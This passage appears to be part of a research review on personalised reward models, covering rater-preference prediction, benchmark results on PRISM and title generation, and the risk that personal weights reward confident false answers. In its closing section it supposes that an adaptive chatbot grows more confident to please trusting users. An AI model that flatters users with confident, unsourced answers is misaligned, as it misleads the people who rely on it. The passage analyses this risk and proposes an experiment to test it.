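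Describing a rater in words worked less well than showing examples. When GPT-4.1 summarised each person's values from their ratings and then used the summary to predict their other scores, its average error was 23.3 points. A short description apparently loses information about how someone judges particular cases.

Traits might help more when a user's earlier choices concern other subjects. In *PACIFIC*, a language model answered multiple-choice questions about what a synthetic user would want. It was right 63% of the time when it saw preferences from other areas of life that expressed the same personality trait, and 29% of the time when those preferences expressed a mixture of traits. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Real people may be less consistent than the synthetic users.

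### Better predictions without better responses

Predicting which response someone prefers is also easier than writing one they would like. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested several personal reward models on three data sets. On PRISM, a shared reward model predicted new users' choices correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the best personal model. New users had supplied only about 14 choices each, which may be too few to make up for the precision lost by fitting each person separately.

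To test the writing itself, the researchers had models write titles for scientific abstracts and compared these with the titles the scientists had chosen. The reward models guided the writing word by word. The table gives results for the largest language model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Guidance | Choices predicted correctly | Word overlap with the real title (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 45.96 |
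| Personal reward model, MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 45.92 |
| Personal reward model, LoRE | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| No guidance | – | 45.46 |
| Relevant examples in the prompt, no reward model | – | 48.90 |

A difference of almost 20 points in accuracy had no visible effect on the titles. Barreto and colleagues' method is likely to have the same problem when it guides writing in this way, because it shares LoRE's basic design. But even the most accurate model improved the overlap by only half a point, so differences in accuracy could have had little effect.

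The likely cause is that the reward models were trained on complete texts and then used to score fragments. A model trained on a cautious user's choices might score a finished warning about kidney disease accurately, yet give no useful guidance on whether an answer should begin with "You" or "Ibuprofen". Barreto and colleagues avoided this by generating up to 40 complete responses and picking the one with the highest personal score. The more responses they generated, the more often their pick beat an ordinary reward model's, although they used formulas rather than people to judge which was better. Rezk and colleagues consider that approach too slow for everyday use, and because of the cost, they did not test fine-tuning a separate model for each user.

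Word overlap is a crude measure, since a scientist might have liked a quite different title, but it is more informative than a reward model's scores for the titles it guided. One method's reward model scored the guided titles above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, even though the guided titles overlapped slightly less with the real ones. A developer who wants to know whether personalisation works should ask the users to compare the responses.

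### What choices cannot reveal

These methods can preserve the effect of a trait that nobody has measured or thought of. A rater's weights reflect whatever consistently influences their choices, whether risk tolerance, medical training or dislike of long answers. A developer who only wants to give people the responses they prefer may not need to know the cause.

The reason for a preference matters when the preference rests on a mistake. Suppose a trusting rater chooses a confident but false explanation of why a factory closed. Another rater chooses the same explanation because they like short answers and did not consider whether it was true. A personal reward model would give positive weight to confident, unsourced answers for both raters, and would keep scoring such answers highly when they were wrong. Under Coyne's account of raters' roles, individual users should not decide the factual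 part of the judgment at all.

Barreto and colleagues' design offers a partial solution, because a developer can add features such as factual accuracy by hand. The developer could then give accuracy the same weight for everyone and let only the other weights vary. If a user's taste for confidence adds 1.5 points to a false answer, a fixed 3-point penalty for inaccuracy would still make it score below an accurate answer that was otherwise equal. This works only if the developer can check accuracy without relying on the same raters.

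Careless raters cause a different error. If a fifth of the raters in the ibuprofen case chose at random, the hedged answer would win 58% of comparisons. A calibrated ensemble would give the direct answer 42% of its votes, although only 32% of raters preferred it. A rater-specific model would give careless raters weights near zero, as it would for raters who read both answers and liked them equally. Repeating comparisons would help identify such non-attitudes, but none of these methods requires it.

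These methods also can't restore people who are missing from the rater pool. An ensemble that matches a pool of 60% cautious raters will be wrong for a public that is 40% cautious. Personal weights can help, since a risk-tolerant user can supply new choices, but only if the model has learned hedging as a separate feature. If every rater had been equally cautious, the labels would not have trained the model to separate hedging from general quality. A new user who wanted unhedged answers could then only lower the weight on quality as a whole.

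### Adapting to a trusting user

Personalisation could reinforce misplaced trust. A trusting user picks confident answers, the model's answers become more confident, and the user then sees fewer caveats that might prompt them to check. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation may strengthen existing biases and create echo chambers, and they keep their ensembles small partly for this reason. They do not discuss trust specifically or test the warning.

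A small ensemble of reward models might not prevent the problem. If one of four models scores confident answers higher, trusting users may choose that one. Showing answers from several models side by side seems safer, because a user who sees both a confident explanation and a tentative one at least learns that the question is unsettled.

An experiment could test whether personalisation reinforces misplaced trust. Researchers would measure people's interpersonal trust and trust in AI, then randomly assign them to spend several weeks using either a shared chatbot or one that adapted to their choices. At the end, everyone would see the same answers, some of them false. If personalisation does reinforce misplaced trust, trusting users of the adaptive chatbot would accept more false answers than equally trusting users of the shared one, and this difference would be smaller among people who were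 wary from the start.
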